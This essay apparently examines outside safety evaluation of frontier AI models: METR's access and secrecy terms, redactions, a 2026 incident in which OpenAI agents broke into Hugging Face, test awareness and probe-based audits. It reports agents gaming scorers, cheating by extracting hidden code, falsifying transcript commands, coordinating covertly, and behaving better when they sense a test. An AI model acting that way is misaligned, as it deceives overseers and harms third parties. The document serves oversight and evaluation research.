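Private organisations also test closed models before release and, like the UK institute, need the developer's consent. Two of the best known are METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. When METR works with a developer, it typically uses an account on the developer's servers and signs a secrecy agreement. Unlike PySyft and the enclaves, which limit what code can do with secret information, the agreement lets people see the information but limits what they may say about it.

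### Accounts and secrecy agreements

For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). Its staff could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and its updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

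In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

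Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives one developer's terms for outside testers. The testers used a version of the model with its safety filters off. The longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks, so it may or may not have reached the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. Testers could send more requests than customers could, up to a cap. The developer also promised not to log or keep their prompts and the model's answers, though some evaluators agreed to share theirs. Bucknall and colleagues were looking for this kind of promise, but an evaluator has no obvious way to check that the developer keeps it.

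METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing fees removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its GPT-5 evaluation to 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR could query GPT-5 and read its full reasoning for some answers. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about matters METR could not test, such as whether training had pushed the model to write reasoning that merely looked good. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report.

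METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Anyone with an API account and the right tasks could have measured this after the release. The reasoning and the checklist helped METR judge whether the model might be hiding greater ability. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer.

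METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions on LessWrong, an online forum. METR had removed details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers cannot check that claim, because they would need the full checklist to judge how far to rely on its answers, which METR itself had to trust OpenAI to give accurately.

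By the following June, a time horizon had become much harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
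|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model would not fully automate AI research. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that relied on them.

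### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

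The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

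They could ask for more data, however, and this changed the investigation. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice:

| Visit | Data from OpenAI | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 selected transcripts, later about 285, plus 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | They could not tell how complete the transcripts were |
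| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with faster access to a model for analysing them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of them already supplied | The combined set included the agents behind well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, but gaps in the transcripts left a bit over 90% of that activity |

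To check for gaps, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those in the second visit's data. OpenAI ran a larger check, which put the coverage at roughly 30%, and then collected the broader set. Without the later visits, the report would have relied on a minority of the evidence, which OpenAI had selected with keyword searches.

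### What the transcripts revealed

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The raw reasoning also gave the investigators evidence about motive. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

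The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found such falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious, small-scale trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The choice was awkward because the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught it making mistakes and describing malicious actions too charitably. METR found no lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them. A rival company's model might have had less in common with the attackers, but OpenAI would have had to send that company its confidential transcripts.

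OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how its research model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Such a statement gives readers some idea of what is missing without revealing it, and other evaluators could easily include one.

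The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR thinks an investigation that also covered the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The access therefore allowed METR to describe in detail what the agents did, but not to assess how well OpenAI had controlled them. California's AI safety law defines reportable incidents narrowly, so OpenAI did not have to report this one, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

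### Influence on what evaluators write

A developer can affect a report without redacting anything. The investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by its conclusions.

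METR had made similar choices earlier in the year in an exercise with several developers. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that METR offered the companies a "silent exit option" and rarely contested redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

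Each choice is defensible for a pilot that depends on volunteers, but together they probably make the public reports more favorable to developers than the evidence justifies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these choices. Common terms for all evaluators would help, because a company could not choose whichever evaluator asked for the least. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR's staff have contributed to one attempt to set such terms, the AEF-1 standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

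Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to explain what the data means. In August, METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the transcripts. Developers could make these conversations easier by telling staff in writing, before an evaluation begins, what they may share and through which channel.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with customers. Apollo Research considers this problem urgent, and developer candor and freedom to publish would not solve it. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer rely on prompts and answers to look for deception.

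Working with OpenAI, Apollo researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning and measured how often the model then took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from its user or developer. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. So o3's belief that it was in a test seems to have made it behave better.

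Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. It found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. When Anthropic used steering to suppress internal signals of recognition in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo therefore asks developers to give evaluators:

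- raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
- activations, so that evaluators can look for recognition the model doesn't mention;
- a version that the developer has already steered to make it less aware of tests, if the developer uses one itself.

Outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works equally well.

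The o3 experiment supports only part of this list. It required control over the model's reasoning text, which ordinary API customers don't have, but it didn't require access to activations. The case for that access depends more on results Anthropic obtained on its own models. Apollo also goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that recognition is always present and always matters. Still, outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures without similar access, and a developer's findings most need checking when they are reassuring about its own model.

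METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour slightly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether that has happened.

### The developers' security objection

Developers worry that each extra form of access gives thieves, competitors and foreign governments another way in. Hurel and colleagues turned this worry into a matrix of access types and risks for their taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. These are some of the ratings:

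| Access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Keeping access after the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Medium | n/a | High | Medium |
| Read internals | High | n/a | Medium | n/a |
| Change internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

The matrix gives developers a reason to treat Apollo's requests differently. Evaluators who read activations mainly create a risk of theft, while those who can change the model could leave a hidden fault that affects every later user. Steering doesn't have to create the second risk, because a developer can apply the change only to the evaluator's own requests, as vllm-lens does, and discard it afterwards. If the developer supplies a steered version of the model, the evaluator doesn't need to see or edit any internals.

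Hurel and colleagues also found that stolen logins and accounts left open make every other risk worse, whatever the depth of access. They consider access to the computing infrastructure the hardest to detect and revoke. They recommend logins that expire automatically, regular checks on who still has access, a checklist for closing accounts, and contracts with an end date. Developers can adopt all of these today without making the evaluation shallower.

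For monitoring, they recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the queries. These measures have a greater drawback, because a developer can't easily take them and also keep a promise not to log an evaluator's questions. One compromise would be to record the time, volume and type of each request without its content, though this would miss an attack that depends on the wording of a prompt.

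Most of the taskforce's examples come from outside AI evaluation. In one, thieves stole login tokens belonging to a chatbot supplier and used them to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Such cases show that giving suppliers and partners access can be dangerous, but they are weaker evidence of how often AI evaluators cause leaks. The taskforce also acknowledges that some of the threats it describes are hypothetical. The objection is therefore a good reason to control deeper access, but it only weakly supports refusing it outright.

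### How much a deeper look adds

Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of deeper access in three kinds of audit. For each, they trained many probes, varying how much of the model each probe could see, how many examples it had and its size. They scored two of the audits on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

One audit looked for lies in the answers of four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 examples without activations scored 0.90 on average. With activations from the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 when trained on 100 examples and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Adding each deeper layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. For this audit, a developer could provide almost all of the benefit by sharing activations from a single layer.

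The second audit tested whether a probe could detect when a developer secretly returned the model's response to a different input. The probe did no better than chance when it had access to only the final decision, and improved with access to more of the model's internals. In this audit, the layer closest to the input helped too. The result is relevant to evaluators who suspect that a developer has tampered with the answers, but the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, far simpler than a language model.

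The third audit estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, and additional queries helped much more than deeper access. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits fit this pattern, since their questions about average outcomes required many records but no access to the algorithm's internals.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the score for one kind of lie was close to chance. More access sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the probe learned quirks of its training examples. An evaluator looking for an unfamiliar form of deception therefore can't rely on activations to reveal it. Goyal and colleagues did not test steering or fine-tuning, which might work better because they change the model's behaviour directly.
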